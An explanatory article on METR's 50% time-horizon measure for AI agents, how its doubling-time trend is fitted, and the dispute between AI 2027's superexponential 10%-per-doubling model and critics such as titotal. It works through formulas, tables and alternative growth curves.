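# Superexponential extrapolation of AI agent time horizons and its critics

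## What a time horizon is and how its trend is drawn

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the same task. An agent is a language model with software tools that let it run commands, read the results and continue over many steps. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025. By then the time horizon of the best models had risen from about a second in 2019 to about an hour, doubling at a fairly regular rate. It has since passed ten hours. Forecasters extend this trend to estimate when AI will manage projects that take people months or years. The simplest extension keeps the rate of doubling constant. Superexponential extrapolation assumes that doublings take less and less time, which brings the projected dates much closer, but critics doubt that the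 evidence supports this assumption.

### Timing people, then testing agents

Ordinary AI benchmarks report the percentage of questions answered correctly, and they quickly become too easy for new models. A test that challenges the models of 2025 gives those of 2019 a score of zero, so the two can't be compared on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by ranking tasks by how long they take humans and including a very wide range of lengths. Its 170 tasks came from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take from one minute to around 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research-engineering problems of eight hours each. The team wrote the other 66 tasks, called SWAA, because the oldest models failed even the easy HCAST tasks. The SWAA tasks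 take a person between one and 30 seconds.

Identifying which of four files is a shell script is a three-second task. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes, and writing custom code for graphics chips to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours.

Professionals with about five years' experience on average were timed on the HCAST tasks, with bonuses for success and speed. Kwa and colleagues measured each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average suited to quantities that vary by ratio (for one hour and four hours, it is two hours). They estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks that had no successful timing. For RE-Bench, they set the length at eight hours because people had that long to do as well as they could. The pass mark is the average score people reached in about that time.

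Then the agents attempted each of the same tasks about eight times, with the same tools. Every attempt counts as either a pass or a fail.

### From passes and fails to a horizon

Agents nearly always pass the short tasks and seldom pass the long ones. For each model METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near zero as the tasks lengthen. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of human time, so the step from one minute to two counts for as much as the step from one hour to two. In the notation of METR (2026), a research note on the modelling assumptions, the probability of success on a task of human time *t* is

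$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

METR estimates *h* and *β* separately for each model, by finding the pair that makes the observed passes and fails most likely. When *t* equals *h* the fraction is one half, whatever the value of *β*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* sets how steeply success falls away on either side. Turning the formula round gives the task length at which the model succeeds with any chosen probability *q*:

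$$t_q=h\left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For the 80% time horizon the bracket comes to one quarter.

Take an agent with *h* of 60 minutes and *β* of 1. The first formula then gives these success rates:

| Human time of the task | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 98% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 11% |

This agent's 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. If *β* were 2, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes, with the 50% horizon unchanged.

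The numbers in the table are close to those of a real model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best performer in Kwa and colleagues' original set. They found that it had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. It could complete about half of the tasks that take people an hour, but it reached 80% success, still a loose standard of reliability, only on tasks that take about a quarter of an hour.

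The 80% figure is not a fully separate measurement, because two parameters describe the whole curve and results at one end affect the fit at the other. One of the paper's main authors pointed out in a January 2026 note for METR that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on its hardest tasks.

Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR gives each task in a family of *n* a weight of 1/√*n*, which makes a family of sixteen count as four tasks. Until March 2026, the fit also mistakenly included a penalty term that made every curve slightly too shallow. According to METR, removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

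### From horizons to a doubling time

The procedure so far does not use release dates, as the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Because the curve fitting does not push the horizons towards any pattern over the years, their exponential rise is an empirical finding. Nguyen and Fithian propose better estimates of the horizons but do not challenge the rise.

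The trend comes from a second, much simpler fit. METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon *H* against its release date *d* and draws the best straight line through the points:

$$\log_2 H = a + b\,d$$

With logarithms to base 2, the slope *b* is the number of doublings per unit of time, and 1/*b* is the doubling time. Suppose one model has a horizon of 15 minutes and another, released 14 months later, has a horizon of 60 minutes. The horizon doubled twice in 14 months, so the doubling time is seven months. With more than two models, the points will not lie exactly on a line, and a least-squares fit gives the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points.

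Kwa and colleagues evaluated 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025 (their own summary gives 11) and found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months. Their estimate was 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days, which is a little more than a threefold increase each year. The 80% horizons were shorter by a factor of four or five but doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 days.

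The models of 2024 and early 2025 were somewhat above the trend line, but there were only six of them, so Kwa and colleagues could not tell a real acceleration from noise. The question is still open after two changes of task suite. In January, METR (2026) released TH1.1, which enlarged the original suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The latest suite, TH2, comes from the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

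### Why the slope matters more than the level

The 2025 paper also makes what it calls a naive forecast of when an AI will reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. A new employee starts to be useful after roughly a month, and according to the paper, a system that could do month-long software projects even half the time would be likely to transform society. If the trend line continues, there is an 80% probability that the date falls between late 2028 and early 2031, with a central estimate of late 2029. Fitting the line to only the 2024 and 2025 models gives a 50% probability that the date falls in 2027 or early 2028.

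The 80% range covers errors in the measured trend, but not the chance that the trend itself will change or that real work differs from the test tasks. Kwa and colleagues thought those two possibilities accounted for most of their uncertainty.

The arithmetic behind such a forecast fits on one line:

$$\text{time to target} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{target horizon}}{\text{current horizon}}\right)$$

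Their example starts from OpenAI's o1, which has a time horizon of 39 minutes, and assumes the horizon doubles every 218 days. One working month is about 257 times as long, or eight doublings, so the horizon would reach a month 4.8 years after o1's release.

If the measured horizon is twice the true one, the true starting point is 19.5 minutes, reaching the target takes nine doublings instead of eight, and the date slips by 0.6 years. If instead the true doubling time is 436 days, twice the estimate, each of the eight doublings takes twice as long and the date slips by 4.8 years. The error in the doubling time has a larger effect because the time remaining is proportional to the doubling time but depends only on the logarithm of the current horizon.

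An error in the level shifts the forecast date by the same amount however distant the target, while an error in the doubling time matters more with every doubling still to come. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the plain-language summary of the paper, puts the delay from a tenfold error in the level at around two years. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four brings forward the date when AI reaches a one-month time horizon by about as much. If METR's tasks overstated AI's time horizon tenfold but the doubling time had fallen to four months, the two effects would roughly cancel out for this target. For a target of several years' work, the faster doubling would far outweigh the overstatement.

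The trend line's slope is better measured than its height. If every human time in the suite were twice too long, every horizon would double, and the line would move up without changing slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, whereas a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, an error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR's strongest people had worked on its hardest tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test that.

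### What the number does not mean

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long an AI can work unattended. The human time is a measure of difficulty. According to METR's running page of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent could also run all night on something easy without having a longer horizon. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one. The long tasks METR has in mind are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous ones.

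An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours may be more reliable on some two-hour tasks than on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours METR found that it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The "50%" therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do half of all tasks of that length every time, or that it has an even chance on each of them.

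An AI with an eight-hour time horizon cannot necessarily do a person's full day of work, and it would be a mistake to give it every task shorter than that. The horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, which is not enough when failure would do serious harm or be hard to spot. According to the January 2026 note for METR, some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile. Task lengths are also based on how long capable newcomers take, such as new hires or contractors, who lack the background of someone who knows the project. And the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the same method to visual computer use, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

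The time horizon measured for any single model is a rough estimate. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from one hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. According to the January note, it is unclear whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. A 10% or 20% difference between two models therefore means very little. The paper's claim was about the trend across many models.

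### Constant and shrinking doubling times

Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays constant. Going from one hour to two takes as long as going from 100 hours to 200, and the plot on a logarithmic scale is a straight line. Growth is superexponential when the doubling time falls, which makes the plot bend upwards. At a constant seven months per doubling, four doublings take 28 months. If the first takes seven months, the second six, the third five and the fourth four, they take 22 months, and the gap widens with further doublings. Many different curves are superexponential. Some bend only slightly, while others reach infinity on a definite date, but over a short period all of them can look much like a straight line.

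The view that growth is superexponential, with a shrinking doubling time, is most closely associated with *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. The group has not retreated. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that 2027 will probably bring an AI researcher good enough for a company to prefer it to the best human team, though they rely on evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research as well as on any curve. Kwa and colleagues at METR accept that the trend must at some point outrun an exponential on the way to an AI that could do every task an expert can, however long, because such a system would have an infinite horizon. Critics deny that anyone knows when this will happen, or how sharply. Some also reject the starting point. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*,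 argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that projections of this kind greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. The objection that bears most directly on the curve is in the January note for METR, which says that growth should eventually become superexponential but that there is little data on how. In the AI Futures Project's model, one parameter governing the change from each doubling to the next can by itself move the arrival of an automated coder, an AI that a company would sooner keep than its human software engineers, from 2028 to 2050.

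## What a shrinking doubling time implies mathematically

In *Timelines Forecast*, the supplement behind the dates in the original AI 2027 forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) thought the doubling time was about as likely to shrink as to stay constant. For the shrinking case, they assumed that each doubling takes a fixed 10% less time than the one before. They published this rule in words and in code, but gave no formula for the horizon at a given date. The computational physicist who writes as titotal derived one in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*.

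### From the rule to the curve

Let *T*₀ be the length of the first doubling and *α* the reduction fraction, the share by which each doubling is shorter than the one before. The second doubling then takes *T*₀(1−*α*), the third *T*₀(1−*α*)², and so on. The time needed for *n* doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

$$t_n=T_0\left[1+(1-\alpha)+\dots+(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]=T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

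To get the horizon at a time *t*, solve this for *n*. Rearranging gives (1−*α*)ⁿ = 1−*αt*/*T*₀, and taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of doublings completed by time *t*. A horizon that starts at *H*₀ and doubles *n* times is *H*₀ multiplied by 2ⁿ, so

$$H(t)=H_0\left(1-\frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

The exponent is negative because the logarithm of a number below one is negative. For *α* = 10%, the exponent is about −6.6. As *t* approaches *T*₀/*α*, the bracket approaches zero, and raising it to a negative power sends the horizon to infinity. That date is called a finite-time singularity. After it, the bracket is negative and the formula stops making sense. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the answer was a complex number.

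The reason is easier to see in the doubling times. After *n* doublings the next one takes *T*₀(1−*α*)ⁿ, which by the rearrangement above equals

$$D(t)=T_0-\alpha t$$

The doubling time therefore falls linearly. With *α* at 10%, each month that passes shortens the next doubling by a tenth of a month, or three days, so the doubling time must eventually reach zero. Each doubling takes 10% of the time remaining before the singularity, which always leaves time for another, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

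### Forty-five months

Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months as of March 2025. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the first four take 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 and 3.28 months. The horizon therefore reaches four hours after 15.5 months, compared with 18 months at a constant doubling time. It becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, in December 2028.

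The forecast requires only a horizon long enough for a superhuman coder, not an infinite one. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding job that a company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The two forecasters, Jurkovic and Lifland, gave central estimates for this horizon of 1.5 months and 10 years of working time, respectively, with 160 hours to a month and 2,000 to a year. Starting from 15 minutes, it takes about 10 doublings to reach 1.5 work months and about 16.3 to reach 10 work years. The table shows how many calendar months it takes to reach each target for different values of *α*.

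| Reduction fraction | 1.5 work months | 10 work years | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (constant) | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

The choice of threshold affects the arrival date much less if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Lifland's and Jurkovic's thresholds differ by a factor of 83, which shifts the arrival date by more than two years with a constant doubling time but by less than eight months under the 10% rule. Lifland's 80% interval for the threshold ran from one month to 1,200 years. This corresponds to arrival after 42 to 104 months with a constant doubling time, but after 28 to 41 months under the 10% rule.

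(Their simulation also makes AI speed up research on the way, which brings the dates forward again. The figures here leave that out.)

Errors in the measured horizon also matter much less when the doubling time shrinks. If METR's tasks overstated the horizon tenfold, reaching 10 work years would take 3.3 more doublings. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, these would add 15 months. Under the 10% rule they would add about two and a half months, because they come at the end, when a doubling takes less than a month.

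The time until the singularity depends on the ratio *T*₀/*α*. Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% interval for the doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months, puts the singularity 25 to 90 months out. Varying *α* between 5% and 15% shifts the date by nearly as much. Yet the first version of the model gave *α* a fixed value, which titotal found hard to excuse for one of the model's most influential parameters. Lifland added uncertainty in *α* in a May 2025 update.

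The same update let the shrinking begin later, at a higher horizon. Suppose the doubling time stays at 4.5 months until the horizon reaches eight hours, then shrinks by 10% per doubling. The five doublings to eight hours take 22.5 months, and the horizon becomes infinite 45 months later, at 67.5 months. It reaches ten work years after 54 months instead of 37. Even a forecaster who is sure that the doubling time will shrink, and sure of the rate, can be off by about a year and a half by misjudging when the shrinking starts.

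### Why the starting horizon drops out

Neither the starting horizon *H*₀ nor the threshold appears in *T*₀/*α*. According to titotal, the curve would still put the superhuman coder before the end of 2029 even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a threshold of a trillion years.

That sounds like a proof that the curve is absurd, but I think it proves less than it seems to.

 The comparison lowers the horizon but keeps the doubling time at 4.5 months, a pace that Lifland and Jurkovic estimated for models with a horizon of 15 minutes. On any one curve of this kind the two go together:

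$$D(H)=T_0\,(1-\alpha)^{\log_2(H/H_0)}$$

A 15-nanosecond horizon is about 36 doublings below a 15-minute one, and for each doubling back along the curve, the doubling time is a ninth longer. At 15 nanoseconds, the doubling time would be 16 years, and the singularity would be 163 years away. Lifland makes the related point in the May 2025 update that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability that growth is already superexponential there.

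This answers the thought experiment but not the worry about measurement. If METR's estimate of today's horizon is badly wrong but its estimate of today's doubling time is right, the predicted date of the singularity does not change.

### Other ways for a doubling time to fall

The 10% rule is one of several ways to make growth superexponential. They are easiest to compare using log₂ *H*, as in METR's trend line, but here the slope changes over time, and the doubling time changes with it. In the table, *t* is time, *t*\* is the date of a singularity, and the other letters are constants.

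| Form | Formula | Doubling time | Finite-time singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | log₂ *H* = straight line, steeper after a break | drops once, then stays constant | no |
| Power law in log horizon | log₂ *H* = *a* + *b*(*t*−*s*)^*γ*, with *γ* > 1 | falls as 1/(*t*−*s*)^(*γ*−1) | no |
| Quadratic in log horizon | log₂ *H* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | 1/(*b*+2*ct*) | no |
| Double exponential | log₂ *H* = *a* + *b*e^(*kt*) | shrinks by a fixed share each month | no |
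| Hyperbola | *H* = *C*/(*t*\*−*t*)^*q* | falls in a straight line to zero | yes |

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's results, includes both the quadratic and the power law. The quadratic is the simplest curve that bends upwards. The power law is more flexible, since an exponent *γ* below one makes growth slower than exponential and a *γ* of exactly one gives the straight line.

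The AI 2027 curve is a hyperbola with *t*\* equal to *T*₀/*α*. Its exponent *q* determines the reduction fraction through *α* = 1 − 2^(−1/*q*), so a 10% reduction corresponds to a *q* of about 6.6. The most familiar hyperbola, with *q* = 1, accelerates much more sharply, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on AI systems that help to build their successors, gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI researchers did the work of doubling computer speeds, and themselves ran on those computers, a first doubling of two years would be followed by a second of one year and a third of six months, and the whole infinite series would take four years.

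Whether a curve has a singularity depends on how fast the doubling times fall, and not merely on whether they fall towards zero. Add up the durations of all the doublings, without end. If the total is finite, the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Two years plus one plus a half and so on comes to four, but one plus a half plus a third plus a quarter grows past any limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* has the general version of this test. If the horizon grows at a rate *f*(*H*) that depends on its current level, the time to infinity is

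$$t^*=\int_{H_0}^{\infty}\frac{dH}{f(H)}$$

and there is a singularity when this integral is finite. For the AI 2027 curve, *f*(*H*) is proportional to *H* raised to the power 1.15. Any power above one is enough for a singularity, however slightly above. With *H* log *H* instead, which also grows faster than *H*, the integral is infinite and the result is a double exponential.

Under a double exponential, the doubling time shrinks by a fixed percentage per month, while under the 10% rule it shrinks by a fixed percentage per doubling. Because doublings come faster and faster, a fixed percentage per doubling amounts to an ever larger percentage per month. The horizon therefore becomes infinite at a finite date under the 10% rule, but never under the double exponential.

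### Five curves from the same starting point

The next table shows how much the choice of curve matters in practice. Every curve starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in about 4.5 months. In the four curves that bend, the doubling time initially shrinks at the same rate, 0.1 months per month. The power law has an exponent of 1.5.

| Curve | Horizon after 18 months | Horizon after 45 months | Months to 1.5 work months | Months to 10 work years |
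|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 4 hours | 1.6 work months | 45 | 73 |
| Power law | 5.6 hours | 1.2 work years | 35 | 53 |
| Quadratic | 5.9 hours | 2.4 work years | 34 | 50 |
| Double exponential | 6.4 hours | 10 work years | 32 | 45 |
| Hyperbola (AI 2027) | 7.2 hours | infinite | 29 | 37 |

After a year and a half, the four bending curves range from 5.6 to 7.2 hours, a smaller gap than the uncertainty in METR's figure for a single model. Two and a quarter years later, they range from about a year of work to infinity. Curves with the same present horizon, the same doubling time and the same rate of shrinkage in that doubling time can therefore give very different long-range forecasts. titotal fitted a hyperbola and another curve with the same number of parameters to METR's data. Both fitted closely, but by 2030 the hyperbola had become infinite and the other curve had reached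 a few months.

### One step or steady shrinking

The top row of that table also covers the case where the doubling time has fallen once and will not fall again. Lifland and Jurkovic cited a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025, against seven months for the whole period from 2019, as evidence of superexponential growth. According to titotal, the drop could equally show a move from one exponential to a faster one, perhaps because companies had begun training models specifically to work as agents. Such a trend is superexponential by definition over the whole period, but it gives no reason to expect the next doubling to be shorter than the last.

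The two readings are hard to tell apart at first. Nine months after a single step to a 4.5-month doubling time, a 15-minute horizon has grown to 60 minutes, compared with 65 under the 10% rule. After 18 months the horizons are four hours and seven hours, and after three years they are 64 hours and about five work years. Researchers can test which reading is right by measuring the doubling time again using only models released after the supposed break. After a single step, the new estimate should match the old one. Under steady shrinking, it should be lower, and lower again the next time. Fitting one smooth curve across the break doesn't help, because two straight lines that meet at an angle look much like a gentle bend.

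Intermediate cases are possible too. Successive steps, each from a new training method, would look like continuous shrinking as long as new methods kept coming. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a smoother version, in which growth starts as an exponential driven by human researchers, the doubling time shrinks continuously as AI takes over their work, and growth settles into a faster exponential once the work is fully automated.

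### When the curve can serve as an approximation

One can defend the AI 2027 curve without believing that the time horizon will ever become infinite. titotal grants that the formula could be treated as an approximation over a short period, and notes that the forecasters stop using it once the horizon reaches their threshold. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defends hyperbolic models in general on similar grounds. Exponential growth also continues forever in theory, but it is still a good model of a population that has yet to fill its habitat. A hyperbola might hold for only a few years and still cover an enormous range of ability, because so much of the growth happens in those years.

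The defence works if the curves reach the target early enough that their exact form hardly matters. This is mostly true of Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 work months. The four bending curves reach it within about six months of each other, so anyone who accepts the starting doubling time and its rate of shrinking gets roughly the same date from all of them. For Lifland's 10 work years, the dates span 16 months, and the hyperbola's is the earliest by eight months. The date for that target depends heavily on the singularity that, according to the defence, readers should ignore, and at 1,200 years the date depends almost entirely on it.

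The doubling times on the way to the target also need to be believable. Under the 10% rule, a doubling at 10 work years takes 25 days. If practical limits keep every doubling to at least two months, growth becomes exponential after 25 months. The curve then reaches Jurkovic's threshold at almost the same time as before, but it reaches Lifland's after 42 months instead of 37, and it no longer has a singularity.

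*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a reason to expect some limit of this kind. It focuses on generation time, the time an AI system needs to produce an improved successor. Better pretraining takes months to develop and new chipmaking equipment can take decades, so the paper argues that generation times are very unlikely to approach zero, which they would have to do for this feedback loop to produce a singularity. Generation time differs from doubling time, however. If a new model came out every four months and each had 16 times the horizon of the last, the average doubling time would be one month. A limit on generation time therefore prevents the horizon from becoming infinite in finite time, but it prevents very short doubling times only if the improvement per generation is also limited.

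The infinity could be real in one sense. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares METR's time horizon to a machine's average time between failures, which becomes infinite if the machine stops failing, even though its reliability has only risen from nearly 100% to 100%. An AI with an infinite horizon would reliably complete tasks of any length like those in METR's suite, but it could still be poor at learning on the job or at original work. On this reading, the singularity would result from the scale used, and reaching it would not require an infinitely capable machine.

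## Reasons offered for expecting the doubling time to shrink

AI 2027 predicts that AI will speed up AI research, but it models that effect separately. The 10% rule covers the possibility that the doubling time would shrink even without that speedup. Lifland gave this a 45% probability and Jurkovic 40%, and each gave another 10% to the doubling time lengthening. Their reasons for thinking it might shrink concern what long tasks demand and how agents learn.

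### An infinite horizon at a finite date

In March 2025, soon after METR published its first time horizons, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued that AI must at some point jump to handling tasks of any length as well as professionals do, which is how he defined artificial general intelligence (AGI). He described an AI that almost always succeeds at tasks that take professionals ten years. Reaching 160 years would take four more doublings, and he found it hard to believe that such an AI would fail at the longer tasks and need another two years of progress to manage them. He suggested that each doubling might take 10% less time than the last, which put AGI in 2028. With AI 2027's starting values, those four doublings would take less than three months.

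Kwa and colleagues also accept that an AGI of this kind would have an infinite horizon. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so if such a system ever arrives, the horizon must have grown faster than any exponential by then.

This logic is sound, but it barely constrains the forecast. It is equally consistent with AGI in 2028 and in 2100, and growth could stay exponential until just before AGI arrives. Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every seven months. It reaches 1.5 work months, Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman coder, after about 55 months. If the doubling time starts to shrink only when the horizon reaches one work year, the date of the superhuman coder doesn't change.

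The argument can even lead to a later forecast for AGI. Someone who thought a ten-year horizon would be enough for AGI, and now decides that it takes an infinite one, has raised the requirement. The forecast moves earlier only if there is a separate reason to think the doubling time will start shrinking early.

Another problem is that Kokotajlo's argument defines the horizon differently from METR. He compares the AI with people who have the same task and plenty of time, so the horizon becomes infinite once AI does better than people on tasks of every length. METR's horizon depends only on whether the AI succeeds, and Kokotajlo accepted that a horizon of this kind could grow smoothly for a billion years without becoming infinite.

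People fail at long tasks too. METR bases a task's length on the human attempts that succeeded, and on its longer tasks, often fewer than half do. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to people, they got a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid for up to eight hours' work on a task. They think this is artificially low, because the pay scheme gave people a reason to guess or give up early. But human failure becomes a bigger problem as tasks get longer. Andrew Wiles took seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which had defeated other mathematicians for centuries. An AI that solved half of all problems like that would probably be better than any living mathematician, but its time horizon would still be finite.

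A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that an AI could be superhuman with a finite time horizon. Someone who works for 40 years and spends a quarter of that time on software does ten years of software work in a lifetime, so the reader argued that an AI that reliably completes ten-year tasks is already superhuman. Its horizon could then keep doubling at the usual pace, just as chess programs kept improving long after they could beat every human player. The reader also argued that an infinite horizon would take infinite energy, because moving ever more one-kilogram blocks takes ever more work. This second argument fails because METR doesn't count many short jobs as one long task.

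Kokotajlo replied with a toy model. A person's performance after *t* hours on a task is *u*₀ + *ut*, and an AI's is *v*₀ + *vt*. The AI starts ahead because it knows more (*v*₀ > *u*₀), but it gains less from each further hour (*v* < *u*). The person catches up where the lines cross, and that point is the AI's horizon:

$$H=\frac{v_0-u_0}{u-v}$$

In the model, the horizon goes to infinity as *v* approaches *u*, although the AI's performance stays finite. Whether the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date depends on how the gap *u* − *v* closes. If the gap shrinks by the same amount every year, *H* follows the sharpest hyperbola of the previous section, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. If the gap shrinks by the same percentage every year, *H* grows exponentially forever. The reader also doubted the straight lines, because extra computing time usually brings an AI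 diminishing gains and eventually none.

The dispute matters because an automated coder may require a very long time horizon, which Lifland estimates at 125 years in the group's later model. With a target that long, the forecast date depends mostly on how much the doubling time shrinks. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a way to reduce this dependence by extrapolating how much AI speeds up coding work. The forecasters are much less uncertain about what speedup corresponds to an automated coder, and they expect only a mildly superexponential trend to matter on that scale.

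### Fewer new skills on longer tasks

Kokotajlo's other argument does give a reason for the bend to start early. If an AI can do tasks of one length but not longer ones, it must lack some skill that the longer tasks need. People have only a finite number of skills that AIs lack. Many of these are already needed for short tasks, and each further increase in length requires fewer new ones. A ten-day project, for example, requires few skills that a one-day project doesn't. If AIs learn skills at a constant rate, each doubling should take less time than the last.

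Lifland and Jurkovic suggested that, for people, two-month tasks seem only a little harder than one-month tasks, while the step from one day to two is larger. They were unsure that this carries over to AIs, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. Elsewhere in AI 2027, the forecasters guessed that going from one week to one year might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. In working time, each of these steps is between five and six doublings, and under the 10% rule, going from a week to a year takes about 60% as long as going from an hour to a week. The guess and the rule roughly agree, as titotal also found, but no measurement supports either.

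One can write the argument as a formula. If the next doubling requires *s* new skills and AIs learn *r* skills a month, the doubling time is

$$D=\frac{s}{r}$$

If *s* falls by 10% with each doubling and *r* stays constant, the result is exactly the AI 2027 curve, and the singularity is the date on which AIs learn the last missing skill. But a finite list of skills does not by itself make each doubling shorter than the one before, because *s* could stay level for a long time, or even rise, before it falls.

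A commenter on *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* asked how the forecasters could rule out that tasks longer than 12 or 48 hours need ways of representing a problem that shorter tasks never need.

titotal's main objection concerns *r*. Today's AIs learn from enormous numbers of examples, and there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. An amateur can get through a one-week job by following tutorials and copying code, titotal suggests, while a one-year job takes someone with years of experience. If that is right, AIs learn the skills for long tasks more slowly. Suppose each doubling needs 10% fewer new skills but each skill takes 11% longer to learn. The two effects cancel and growth stays exponential. titotal has not worked in an AI laboratory and offers this as a doubt, but it shows what evidence the skills argument lacks. Its supporters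 need to show that *s* falls faster than *r*, and they have measured neither.

### Training agents by trial and error

AI companies can partly get around the shortage of examples with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own examples by attempting tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Learning from long tasks still takes a lot of compute, because an agent may work for a long time before it gets a single pass-or-fail result.

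Kwa and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents could explain why horizons seemed to grow faster from 2024. They think the faster pace would last if this training extends horizons more efficiently than the older method of training on ever more text, but growth would slow if companies made the easiest gains first and then ran out of them. On balance, they expected agent training to raise the growth rate.

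If agent training gives a one-time fourfold increase in the horizon and the underlying doubling time stays at seven months, every later milestone arrives 14 months sooner. The doubling time appears shorter while the gain is coming in, then returns to seven months. If agent training instead permanently halves the doubling time, it halves the remaining wait for every milestone.

Lifland and Jurkovic cited agent training as a possible cause of the recent speed-up, but neither's argument supports the 10% rule, which would require agent training to become more productive with every doubling.

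### The gap between internal and public models

The original AI 2027 forecast also argued that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. According to rumour, OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training run seven months before its release, while xAI released Grok 3 after about one month. Lifland and Jurkovic took the narrowing gap as a further sign of superexponential growth.

titotal pointed out that it makes real progress slower than it looks. Take two models released 24 months apart, the second with 16 times the horizon of the first. Judged by release dates, the horizon doubled every six months. But if the first model was ready seven months before its release and the second only one month before, they were really 30 months apart, and the doubling time was 7.5 months. A narrowing gap can therefore make a recent speed-up appear in the data when the underlying pace hasn't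 changed. (The correction is itself uncertain, since GPT-4 probably improved during those seven months.) Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

Companies have better models internally than the public can test, and Lifland and Jurkovic allow about 1.2 months for this gap in their forecast. The adjustment shifts the dates slightly but doesn't change the shape of the curve.

### A constant chance of failure

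None of these arguments explains why an agent that can do an eight-hour task should fail at a 16-hour one, which may be little more than one eight-hour task after another. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple explanation. Suppose that for every minute of human time in a task, the agent has the same small chance of making a mistake that ruins the whole attempt. Its success rate then halves with each added horizon length, as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life:

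$$p(t)=2^{-t/H}=e^{-\lambda t},\qquad H=\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

Here *λ* is the hazard rate, the chance of failure per unit of human time. An agent with a horizon of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, and a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The table compares this with METR's logistic curve for an agent with a one-hour horizon and a *β* of 1.

| Human time of the task | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 8 hours |
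|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 98% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 11% |
| Constant hazard rate | 99% | 84% | 50% | 6% | 0.4% |

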